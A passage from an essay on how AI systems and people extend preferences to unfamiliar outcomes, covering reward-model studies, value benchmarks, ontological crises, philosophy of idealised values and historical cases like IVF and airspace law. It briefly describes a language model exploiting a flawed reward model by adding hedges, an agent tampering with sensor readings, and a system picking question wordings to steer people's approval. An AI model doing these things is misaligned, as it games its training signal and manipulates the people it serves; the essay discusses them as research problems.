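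Even the way a network turns its internal state into a score affects how it extrapolates. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two common types. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the network's internal representation of an answer. An implicit one uses

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the language model now gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The two types can start from the same language model and learn from the same data with the same training objective.

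Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models from six language models. When they paraphrased the test answers or translated them into another language, the explicit models were usually more accurate. On mathematics and computer code, which were new subjects, the implicit models did as well or better. The researchers attribute the first result to the formula for the implicit score, which ties the score to particular words. Training that raises the score of one answer can therefore leave the score of a synonymous answer unchanged or even lower it.

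Implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. On new puzzles, the implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time but failed to produce a single correct route. This result counts against the earlier suspicion that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

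### Rewording answers and ranking equal ones

A single reward model can also reverse its ranking of two answers when their wording changes but their meaning doesn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models, two of which were among the best on a standard benchmark. It started with pairs of answers that a model ranked correctly. A program found the words each score was most sensitive to, GPT-4o replaced them with wording of the same meaning, and the process repeated until the model reversed its ranking.

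Another test added a sentence to each answer. In one example, the question was when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The answer counted as correct gave 2 August 1776, and the other gave 4 July. The ranking flipped when the first answer ended with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the second with an assurance that it was helpful and safe. The study counts this as a change that preserves meaning. That is debatable, since a warning gives a reader some reason for doubt, so the paraphrases are better evidence.

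The study kept only the pairs whose ranking it had reversed by rewording, so its results show that such rewordings exist but not how often ordinary rewording reverses a ranking. Their existence alone is a problem for optimisation, because training against a reward model is a search for wordings that score well.

Errors caused by added sentences were easier to repair than errors caused by paraphrases. On data about harmless answers, a method that learns a correction from the network's internal features restored the right ranking for one of the two leading models in 81 per cent of the pairs with added sentences, but in only 21 per cent of the paraphrased pairs.

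Reward models also score equally good answers differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct. One popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3, Farah −19.3, and Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8.

On a benchmark of questions with several equally good answers, four leading reward models scored correct answers above incorrect ones in 93 to 99 per cent of pairs. But they gave equally good answers roughly equal scores in only 35 to 45 per cent of pairs. Scores counted as roughly equal if they differed by no more than a tenth of the spread of scores for that question. Most tests of reward models measure only whether they score correct answers above incorrect ones.

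The two results are compatible, and the combination is harmful. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and an incorrect one 0, and the reward model adds or subtracts up to 4.9 points for style. Correct answers then score between 5.1 and 14.9, and incorrect ones between −4.9 and 4.9, so the reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. But once a language model answers every question correctly, it can raise its score only by changing its style, which can add up to 9.8 points, almost as many as the 10 it gained from being correct.

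In a similar experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80 per cent of the pairs, a correct answer was preferred to an incorrect one. In the other 20 per cent, the two answers were equally correct, and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly". A language model trained against this reward model first became better at following instructions, then became worse as its answers filled up with hedges. When hedging was preferred in only 10 per cent of the pairs, performance still declined, but by less.

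The mixture contained no pairs of a correct, confident answer and an incorrect, hedged one. The data therefore contained no direct evidence about how to weigh correctness against hedging, and the reward model had to extrapolate. Similarly, Mara's scores for lives in which satisfaction and enjoyment were equal didn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

As a remedy, the researchers grouped scores that were too close to distinguish reliably and treated all answers in a group as equal. In 24 comparisons between raw and grouped scores, grouping clearly improved the trained language model in 10 and never clearly made it worse. All these tests started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unclear how far the result applies to larger models.

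### Values and surface features

The *Deep Value Benchmark* is the most direct test of how models extrapolate a person's preferences. It gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient values making informed decisions, or that the patient likes family doctors. The two conclusions lead to different advice when the patient needs a specialist who explains things well.

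The benchmark sets up such coincidences deliberately. Each set of examples describes a user who always prefers one value combined with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm in formal language, over another combination, such as justice in informal language. The test then swaps the features, and the model must predict whether the user will choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. The values come from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The users' choices are artificial, but human raters checked that the features seemed superficial and that neither version of a feature seemed clearly better.

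Nine language models followed the value in 30 per cent of about 105,000 predictions. The rate for individual models ranged from 23 to 40 per cent, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, since none of the examples separated the value from the surface feature. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent, apparently because they often focused on the surface features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33 per cent, still well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

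The models were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. The 30 per cent figure may not hold for current models.

Following the surface feature is not necessarily an error. The examples fit both readings perfectly, so the result is evidence of a bias in how the models extrapolate, not of a failure to fit the data. The bias may even lead to reasonable predictions, since someone who chose the formal assistant 40 times out of 40 may simply like formality. The benchmark's creators accept that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rates.

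Even when the models were explicitly told which reading to use, they followed the surface feature about two thirds of the time. This is an error on either view of the original task. The models did well in a separate test that named the values for them, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out which value the examples have in common.

Human participants also did well when told a user's preferred value, predicting the matching choice in 91 per cent of cases. But the models had to infer the value from examples, so this figure is not a human score on the same task.

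Another reason to favour the value, unrelated to prediction, is that wrongly ignoring it can do more harm. An assistant that wrongly ignores a taste for formal language will annoy its user, whereas one that wrongly ignores a concern about harm may hurt somebody. This difference can justify caution about the surface reading even if that reading is more likely. The benchmark could not register such caution, because it allowed only "Option A" or "Option B" and had no answer for cases where the examples left the question open.

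## Whether there is a right answer for cases nobody has faced

Mara may prefer one of two outcomes even if her choices don't show which. De Font-Reaulx, for example, had always disliked scorpions in the bedroom, though he had never shown it. Such cases involve only *underdetermination*, meaning that the data fit several rankings but a fact about the person makes one of them correct. Or Mara may have no preference between the two outcomes. This is *indeterminacy*, and any ranking of the pair then goes beyond the facts about her.

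More data can cure only underdetermination. Let $D$ be what an observer has learned about Mara's preferences so far, and $F$ the complete facts about them. Write $\mathcal{R}(D)$ for the set of complete rankings that agree with $D$, and $\mathcal{R}(F)$ for the set that agree with $F$. If the observer has made no mistakes, $D$ is part of $F$, so

$$\mathcal{R}(F) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(D).$$

Each new answer can shrink $\mathcal{R}(D)$, but never to anything smaller than $\mathcal{R}(F)$. With enough answers, we can identify the ranking if $\mathcal{R}(F)$ contains only one, but we can't use answers to choose between two rankings that are both in $\mathcal{R}(F)$.

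The person in the earlier example had ranked four familiar outcomes and faced two novel ones, $x$ and $y$, so 30 complete rankings agreed with her choices. Suppose she would prefer either novel outcome to everything familiar but has no preference between $x$ and $y$. Comparing each of them with the familiar outcomes cuts the 30 rankings to two, and further questions don't help. If an interviewer insists on an answer, she will give one and the record will look complete, but that last answer will come from the interviewer's insistence, not from a preference of hers.

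Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, also distinguishes preferences that people have not yet expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. An AI system can ask for more feedback to fill in missing detail, but it needs another way to resolve the ambiguity when the preferences themselves are underdefined.

### When the terms of a preference stop applying

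Some preferences don't apply to a novel outcome because they are about things that the outcome, properly described, doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies this problem in machines. An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects and states in its model of the world. Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic, or don't appear at all, it can no longer evaluate a state of the region. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. One could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which remain defined under any model, but he rejects this because the builders care about the region itself, and an agent can tamper with readings.

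De Blanc's worked example is a corridor. An agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. "The right end" and "one step past the third cell" were the same place in the old model, but they are different places in the new one. De Blanc finds the right end a much more natural reading of the goal, though he grants that the cell next to it is slightly plausible.

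To choose a translation, he compares the structure of the two models. A computer searches for a map $\phi$ from new cells to old ones and a second map from old cells to new ones, so that either model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the other model, makes a move there and translates back, the result should match the original model's prediction as closely as possible, and so should what the agent would see. The map may spread one new cell over several old ones. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the share of new cell $j$ that counts as old cell $i$, the new cell's utility is

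$$U'(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i).$$

The best of ten searches matched each end with the corresponding old end. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells, with shares of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

But if the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about a half. The agent's old preferences don't determine whether a half is correct. Colthurst (2013) objects that the method in general produces something with the right mathematical form that probably isn't the utility function the robot really wants. He also thinks the translation usually comes with the evidence for the new model. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities.

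Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, argues that people face the same difficulty. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), he imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function can't process the new inputs, and the robot crashes. People's everyday model treats the self, other people and dumb matter as basic, and treats pain like a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. According to Wei Dai, people cope by keeping the everyday model and consulting physics where it helps. He doubts that this will work if one person can have countless copies or if minds merge without clear boundaries, and he thinks there may be no principled way to translate values from one model to the other.

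One reader replied that everyday values already apply to the physical world, because one definite process leads from the world to a person's picture of it, and another leads from that picture to a value judgement. Combined, they lead from the world to the judgement. This seems right for a neighbour with a broken leg. It is less helpful for a merged mind, because there the first process fails to produce a picture containing separate people.

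Wei Dai's robot that dislikes blue cells, discussed earlier, is a purer case. It was a reply to Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), which describes a robot that shoots a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. The robot fires at a blue hologram and ignores the projector, and if it is fitted with a colour-inverting lens, it shoots at yellow things. Alexander concludes that it has no goal and merely runs its program. Wei Dai replaced it with a robot that models the world as a flat grid of cells, has a goal, and predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. The real world contains no such cells, so it is unclear what the robot's goal would mean there.

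A robot that shoots blue objects might want fewer objects that reflect blue light, fewer blue signals from its camera, or fewer blue cells in its model. Shooting blue objects in plain view serves all three goals, but covering the camera would fully achieve the goal about signals and do nothing for the goal about objects. An observer could read the whole program and predict every shot the robot will ever fire without finding anything that favours one of these goals over the others, so the robot's goal is indeterminate.

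### Correlated features that come apart

Most changes are less drastic than the loss of a whole ontology. Armstrong calls the general problem *model splintering*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates it with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. This was easy to check, and the other signs of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, always went with it. Modern surgery can stop a patient's heart without the other signs following. The patient may be walking the next day, but a police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

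In Armstrong's formal version, a new model describes situations in more detail than the old one, and a map $q$ turns each new description $e$ into an old one by leaving out the added detail. A reward function $R'$ on the new model is an acceptable successor to the old function $R$ if

$$R'(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every situation the old model covered. Elsewhere $R'$ is free. The reward has splintered when several natural successors disagree about situations that can now arise. Extra detail doesn't always have this effect. If doctors discover a further sign of death that always accompanies the others, every successor still gives the same verdicts.

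In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places unfamiliar cases on a continuum from visiting a slightly unfamiliar place to changing one's whole ontology. He says there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept and sometimes several.

Armstrong designed one example to be hard to judge. A company trains an AI chief executive on good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. The system switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions. Shareholders receive prototypes at the annual meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shares are worthless, but the shareholders own the only such teddies in existence, as the system had planned from the start. The teddies bring them prestige,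 listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts very well.

The share price and the benefit to shareholders used to go together, but in this case they do not. Armstrong thinks this mismatch is manageable, since one can try to measure the teddies' value to their owners and compare it with the loss. It is harder to say whether anyone should make such creatures. People may compare them with pets, servants or other uses of human tissue, and Armstrong expects their verdict to depend on which comparison comes to mind first and how they heard the story.

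Armstrong would want more information before deciding, particularly about whether the teddies can suffer, and research could reduce that uncertainty. But if two people knew everything about the teddies and still disagreed because one had started from pets and the other from servants, there would be nothing left to find out. Armstrong adds that people's extrapolations may vary without being foolish. Hardly anyone concludes that the chief executive should hack the stock ticker.

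### Judging an outcome by meeting it

De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. That judgment may be what makes one verdict about the teddies correct. This view fits common sense. A sugar cube is soluble even if it never gets wet, and Macron's cousin dislikes scorpions in the bedroom even if he never finds one. If all preferences were like this, novel outcomes would at most be underdetermined.

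In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises the difficulty that some experiences change the person doing the judging. She imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love it and that no human could understand what it is like. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent, which can change both what people know and what they care about most.

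Suppose Mara, who has no children, rates her present life at 7 and the prospect of parenthood at 4. If she had a child, she would rate parenthood at 9 and a childless life at 3. Parenthood is better, 9 to 7, if we use the rating she would give each life while living it, but worse, 4 to 7, if we use her present ratings for both. Further interviews could make all four ratings more exact, but they wouldn't settle which two to compare.

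De Font-Reaulx's definition favours the comparison of 9 with 7. Applied as a general rule, it would rank an outcome in which a drug makes people delighted with whatever happens to them above almost everything else, although many people who think about such a drug today are horrified. The definition also does not clearly apply to a future without people, since nobody would be there to encounter it. Paul suggests that people facing a choice that would change them should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This replaces a comparison of the two lives with a preference about discovery.

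The objection doesn't apply to every novel outcome. Encountering a scorpion changes very little about what a person wants from a bedroom. The definition works well when the encounter gives someone information without changing what they care about.

### What a wiser self would want

Another answer, given by ideal-advisor theories, is that the correct ranking is the one a person would reach after ideal reflection. Peter Railton gave an influential version in 1986. His traveller Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. This informed preference seems to be the better guide to what is good for Lonnie. The theory also accounts for mistakes like Ben's at the shop shelf.

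Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI system would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where those extrapolated wishes converge.

A reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* argued that people are better off than Wei Dai's robot. If physics turned out to be very strange and somebody asked him what he really wanted, he could say he wanted to defer to a smarter version of himself. Another reader imagined a robot that gives the same answer and then goes back to shooting blue things. Asking to defer to a smarter version of yourself is only useful if something determines which version that is.

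Carlsmith discusses this problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He had long leaned towards the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He groups his doubts about this view under circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. The view is circular if a person needs values to choose which idealisation to trust. It is indeterminate if different ways of idealising a person produce different values and nothing about the person determines which are right.

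A small version of a problem from Derek Parfit's work on population ethics shows how this could happen. It adds a third outcome, $A^+$, to the two populations compared earlier:

| Outcome | Who lives | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 10 people at level 8 | 80 | 8 |
| $A^+$ | The same 10 at level 8, and 90 more at 0.1 | 89 | 0.89 |
| $B$ | 100 people at level 1 | 100 | 1 |

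Many people find $A^+$ at least as good as $A$, because it only adds lives worth living to $A$. They find $B$ better than $A^+$, because it has more welfare, in total and on average, and shares it equally. But they also find $A$ better than $B$. These three judgements form a cycle, so people who reflect on them have to give one up.

Suppose someone commits to two of the judgements, then gives up the remaining one when she notices the conflict. If she first compares $A^+$ with each of the others, she will conclude that $B$ is better than $A$. If she first compares $B$ with each of the others, she will conclude that $A$ is better than $A^+$, which means that adding happy people made things worse. If she first compares $A$ with each of the others, she will conclude that $A^+$ is better than $B$. Each starting point leads to a consistent ranking that gives her no further reason to change her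 mind. Philosophers have discussed the problem for more than forty years without agreeing on which judgement to give up.

Real people may hold some of the three judgements more firmly than others, in which case the route would matter less. But there is evidence that training doesn't make people immune to the effect of order. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as other people's. David Sobel made a related objection to ideal advisors in 1994. He argued that an advisor who compares lives needs to know each one from the inside, and that how a life seems may depend on which lives came before it.

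Carlsmith calls the amount of divergence an empirical question and guesses that the starting point matters a fair amount. He doubts that an idealised self would have authority over him in any case. If he could create either a world he doesn't understand, which is the favourite of a vastly expanded version of himself, or a world of puppies playing in the grass, the puppies would look like the safer choice. He concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, and that they have to create themselves, often in the present.

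One reader suggested idealising a person in very small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. He conceded that even the early steps involve value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and different procedures would favour different ones.

The theory can still be useful. Lonnie's case is easy because almost any sensible way of informing him leads to the same answer, clear fluids. Yudkowsky requires convergence, so his proposal gives no instruction in the hard cases. This amounts to conceding that ideal reflection does not rank some outcomes.

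### Preferences that form when someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic defended a more radical view, that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it. Their best-known evidence is a 1971 experiment with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing \$1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing \$2. The bets are worth almost the same on average, \$3.95 and \$3.94.

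The 173 participants first chose between the bets in six such pairs. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each if they owned it. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them, or 73 per cent, put a higher price on the long shot. If $X$ is the price of the long shot and $Y$ the lower price of the safe bet, these answers give

$$\text{safe bet} \succ \text{long shot} \sim X \succ Y \sim \text{safe bet},$$

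where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". No utility function fits this circle.

Random error doesn't explain the pattern well, because it would produce reversals in both directions, and the opposite reversal was much rarer. The usual explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. Asking more questions of both types would only make the two tendencies easier to see. If an observer fitted a single utility function to all the answers, the function's ranking of the bets could depend on how many questions of each type the observer had asked.

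People who believe in settled preferences can reply that one of the two methods is misleading. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of money. They attributed about two thirds of the reversals to overpricing of the long shot alone and about a tenth to circular choices. So most participants may have preferred the safe bet all along and been bad at naming prices. This interpretation uses choices as the standard for judging prices, which is reasonable for bets of a few dollars, but it is less obvious which method should be the standard for the teddies.

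Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people construct preferences but stress that they construct them from evaluations. On their account, a person evaluates the options by several concepts, such as health, honesty or beauty, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The evaluations can be stable even if the resulting preference is not. If Mara knows what 2,000 milligrams of caffeine would do to her heart, she will refuse the new drink however the café describes it. Several answers are possible mainly when the evaluations conflict and the person has no practised way of weighing them.

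If the wording of a question can help create the answer, whoever asks has some power over the result. A system that could predict the answer to every possible wording could choose the wording that gets people to approve whatever it already favoured.

### Pairs with no ranking

A person may also finish deliberating and still have no preference. Tan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good, which Tan and colleagues call a *preferential gap*.

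A small bonus helps to distinguish a gap from a tie. Call staying $S$ and emigrating $E$, and let $E^+$ be emigrating with an extra \$100, which the person certainly prefers to $E$. If $S$ and $E$ were exactly equally good, the \$100 would have to tip the balance:

$$E^+ \succ E \sim S \quad \text{implies} \quad E^+ \succ S.$$

Most people who are torn between poverty and dictatorship would still be torn if one of the options came with \$100, so they don't consider the options equal. Tan and colleagues also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that incomplete preferences occur.

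One objection is that people with gaps in their preferences can lose out through a series of trades. Someone who holds $E^+$ has no preference against swapping it for $S$, and then none against swapping $S$ for $E$, which would leave her \$100 worse off. But she can keep the gap and still avoid this loss by refusing any trade that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already given up.

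Ignorance is harder to rule out. The person may be torn because she doesn't know how bad poverty would be or how strict the government is, and \$100 is trivial next to what she might learn. She could have a preference she hasn't discovered. If she is still torn after being given this information, and her answer under pressure changes with the order of the questions, a gap in her preferences becomes the better explanation. This evidence is never conclusive, since she could always learn or consider something else.

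Gaps seem especially likely among novel outcomes. Someone choosing between two careers can draw on the experience of people who made similar choices, but nobody has practice weighing the interests of a teddy bear grown from brain tissue against those of its owner.

### Moral facts

Moral realists think that some of these questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone prefers. Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* describes the strongest form of this view, which holds that moral judgements are true only if there are facts beyond the natural world, and that such facts exist. Realism fits the way people approach the teddies. They look for reasons and worry about getting the answer wrong, which would make little sense if any answer they settled on were as good as any other. If the teddies suffer, it also seems wrong to say that their suffering matters only because somebody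 cares about it.

The usual objection is that if moral facts are not part of the natural world, it is unclear why people's moral beliefs should match them. Realists can answer that mathematical knowledge raises a similar puzzle, yet people still know mathematics. But mathematicians can usually settle disputes by proof, and philosophers have no comparable way to decide which judgement about $A$, $A^+$ and $B$ to give up.

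Moral facts would also settle only some cases. Many novel outcomes will differ in ways that are matters of taste, and it would be odd to insist that either a lover of vanilla ice cream or a lover of peanut butter ice cream must be mistaken. Even where moral facts apply, they don't determine what a person prefers. If it is a fact that nobody should make the teddies, a perfect extrapolation of the shareholders' preferences might still show that the shareholders want them.

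## How people extend their preferences step by step as technology changes

*Gradual generalisation* means extending preferences in small steps, with new experience and judgement at each step. New possibilities usually arrive a few at a time, and most resemble something people already know, so nobody has to judge teddy bears grown from brain tissue, merged minds and a drink with 2,000 milligrams of caffeine all at once.

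A step begins when a technology makes some nearby novel outcome possible. A few people try it, and they and their neighbours live with the results, argue about them and sometimes change their minds. Once people have settled judgements about the outcome, it belongs to the familiar range, and they judge the next novelty from there. Write $K_t$ for the familiar range after $t$ steps and $J_t$ for people's judgements about it. The process runs

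$$(K_0, J_0) \to (K_1, J_1) \to (K_2, J_2) \to \dots$$

The familiar range only grows, but people can revise old judgements, so $J_1$ need not contain everything in $J_0$. One-step extrapolation fits a model to $J_0$ and uses it to rank every outcome. In gradual generalisation, people use $J_0$ only to decide whether the outcomes just outside $K_0$ are worth trying.

Mara's café orders fit both the utility function that keeps rising with caffeine and the one that turns down at 200 milligrams. Suppose the café offers her a drink with 220 milligrams before it offers one with 2,000. The rising function assigns the new drink a utility of 220 and the other assigns it 180, so only the rising function ranks it above a drink with 200 milligrams. If Mara feels worse after the stronger drink, the rising function is wrong, and the only harm from testing it is one jittery morning. If she likes it better,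 she can try 240 next. She will never learn how she ranks 2,000 milligrams against 3,000, but she doesn't need that ranking to choose between the drinks she is offered.

### Who owns the air

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a legal example taken from the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In Sotala's account, American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". The aeroplane then raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Justice William Douglas wrote that "common sense revolts" at letting every landowner sue.

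Sotala's point is about models that record what people prefer but not why. Such a model would contain the judgement that ownership extends upwards without limit, but nothing from which to infer that high flights do landowners almost no harm. People could revise the rule sensibly because they knew what it was for.

The story is accurate about the old doctrine but omits that the Court ruled for the landowners, by five votes to two according to Smithsonian Magazine. The full opinion, in FindLaw's *United States v. Causby*, describes a family with a small chicken farm near a North Carolina airport. Private planes had flown over the farm since 1934 and bothered the family somewhat. In 1942 Army bombers began using the airport on an approved path that crossed the farm at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens flew into the walls in fright and died, and the family gave up the business.

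The Court said the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world". But it also held that flights "so low and so frequent" that they directly interfere with the use of land take something from the owner, and that the government must pay for it. It reasoned that nobody could put up a building, plant a tree or even run a fence without control of the air just above the ground.

Before aeroplanes, "the owner controls the whole column of air" and "the owner controls as much air as the use of the land requires" led to the same ruling in nearly every dispute, such as one about a neighbour's overhanging roof. An airliner at 10,000 feet violates only the first rule, but a bomber at 83 feet violates both. Knowing the purpose of the old rule was enough to decide these two cases, which supports Sotala's view. It wasn't enough to determine how high the owner's control extends, and the Court declined to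 fix a height.

Later cases raised questions that the 1946 ruling had not covered. In 1977 an English court rejected a landowner's claim over an aerial photograph of his house, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that police could look into a backyard from the air without a warrant. Each time, the judges had more experience with aircraft than earlier judges and a narrower question to answer.

The case is weaker evidence about preferences than about rules. A law determines what landowners may claim, which can differ from what they want. Many farmers would presumably still have liked to own the whole column of air above their land and charge the airlines a toll.

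### Opinion before and after the first IVF birth

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb, had never produced a baby until Louise Brown was born in England on 25 July 1978. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans said producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* reports that in August 1978, 60 per cent of Americans favoured IVF and 53 per cent said they would be willing to try it if they couldn't have a child.

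The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that one healthy baby changed public opinion. Someone could think that a procedure goes against God's will and still not want to deny it to a childless couple. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes the whole story. It says that the birth inspired wonder and hope from the start, and complains that some people want to rewrite the history. Neither source is neutral, since *Reason* is a libertarian magazine and the Center campaigns for limits on human genetic technology.

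If there was a change, its speed is also hard to explain by gradual generalisation. In August 1978 nobody had lived with IVF for long. Kiefer notes in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that critics at the time objected on health grounds as well as ideological ones. A single birth was hardly enough evidence to answer them. That evidence came later, from more than a million IVF births over the next 25 years.

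*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that in Australian polls, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001, and support for paying for it from public health insurance rose from 70 per cent to 79 per cent by 2000. This fits the idea that judgements settle with experience, but most Australians approved from the beginning, so the polls show a growing majority rather than a reversal of opinion.

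A new technology can make a dispute less important before people settle it, so that they no longer have to extend their preferences to that case. A slight majority of Americans generally opposed research cloning, the creation of cloned human embryos for research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Summary of Public Opinion Polls* explains that the question then became much less important, because scientists had found a way to make stem cells matched to a patient without creating embryos.

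### New values and old words

Experience with a technology can change people's values as well as their opinion of the technology. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, the philosopher Philip Nickel (2025) describes a common picture in which a whole society drops one set of values and adopts another, as when the contraceptive pill helped to replace chastity with sexual freedom. He argues that this picture leaves out two other patterns.

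In *emergent* change, people form values for a new activity without giving up any they had. Nickel imagines a teenager in California in the 1990s who discovers the Internet and comes to care about open access and playful anonymity, while his parents don't understand computers. In *differential* change, the values of different groups change in different ways. The pill, for example, had a different meaning for many Black Americans. They had only recently won back control over having children after slavery, and birth-limiting technologies, including forced sterilisation, helped to stigmatise Black fertility.

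If Nickel is right, a society that extends its preferences step by step may end up with several extended rankings. He expects some technologies to produce stalemate, or arbitrary outcomes in which different jurisdictions make different choices. He offers these as hypotheses that still need testing against historical cases.

Nickel also uses the philosopher John Dewey's distinction between valuing and values, which Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina applied to technology in 2022. Valuing is an immediate reaction for or against something, while a value is a concept that people can name and use in arguments. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of the right to be forgotten. People disliked finding that the Internet kept old photographs and posts indefinitely before anyone turned that dislike into a right.

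A study of people's choices in 1970 could not have measured how much they valued being forgotten, because forgetting happened by default in almost every outcome they faced and they never had to give anything up for it. The same is true of any good that is present in all familiar situations. People learn how much they value such a good when a technology takes it away.

Two familiar situations can also combine into an unfamiliar one. Nickel observes that employees increasingly accept automated surveillance at work, but people don't accept it at home. These settled judgements don't determine whether such surveillance is acceptable when an employee works from home.

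Sometimes people lack the words to say what they are judging. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguishes three ways in which a technology can upset a concept:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | No existing concept fits | Taking a baby out of an artificial womb is not quite "giving birth" |
| Overlap | Several concepts fit, and they conflict | A social robot seems both animate and inanimate |
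| Misalignment | A concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with people's values on reflection | Treating a robot as something that people can wrong |

People disagree about whether the last example belongs there. It relies on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's view that extending moral concern to robots would cause serious harm, but others think robots may deserve some moral status.

In an overlap, two concepts each have some claim to the same case. This resembles two fitted models that diverge on a new case. For example, when a patient on a mechanical ventilator has a beating heart but a brain that has stopped working, there are reasons to say "alive" and reasons to say "dead". People notice an overlap because they start to argue. A misalignment is easier to miss because everyone goes on applying the concept without difficulty. As with the reward models that all favoured lists,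 people's agreement is no sign that they are right.

People sometimes extend an old concept to a new domain with little trouble. Hopster's examples are "digital well-being" and "genetic privacy". Culture also matters, since a robot that seems alive is less puzzling in a community that already thinks of artefacts as having agency.

### Gradual domain adaptation

Researchers can measure a version of step-by-step extension in machine learning. In *gradual domain adaptation*, a program learns from labelled examples in one setting, the source, and has to perform well in a very different one, the target. In between, it receives batches of unlabelled examples that shift slowly from source to target.

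In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analyse a simple method that trains a classifier on labelled source examples and uses it to label the next batch. The method then trains a new classifier on those labels and repeats the process with each batch until it reaches the target.

Suppose the examples lie on a line, with one class at 0 and the other at 4. A program trained on them puts its boundary halfway, at 2. Every year both classes move one unit to the right. After a year they are at 1 and 5, and the old boundary still separates them, so the program labels the new batch correctly and moves its boundary to 3. After five years of this, the classes are at 5 and 9 and the boundary is at 7. A program that skipped the years in between would still have its boundary at 2, so it would put all the examples in the same class, and training on those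 labels would reinforce the mistake.

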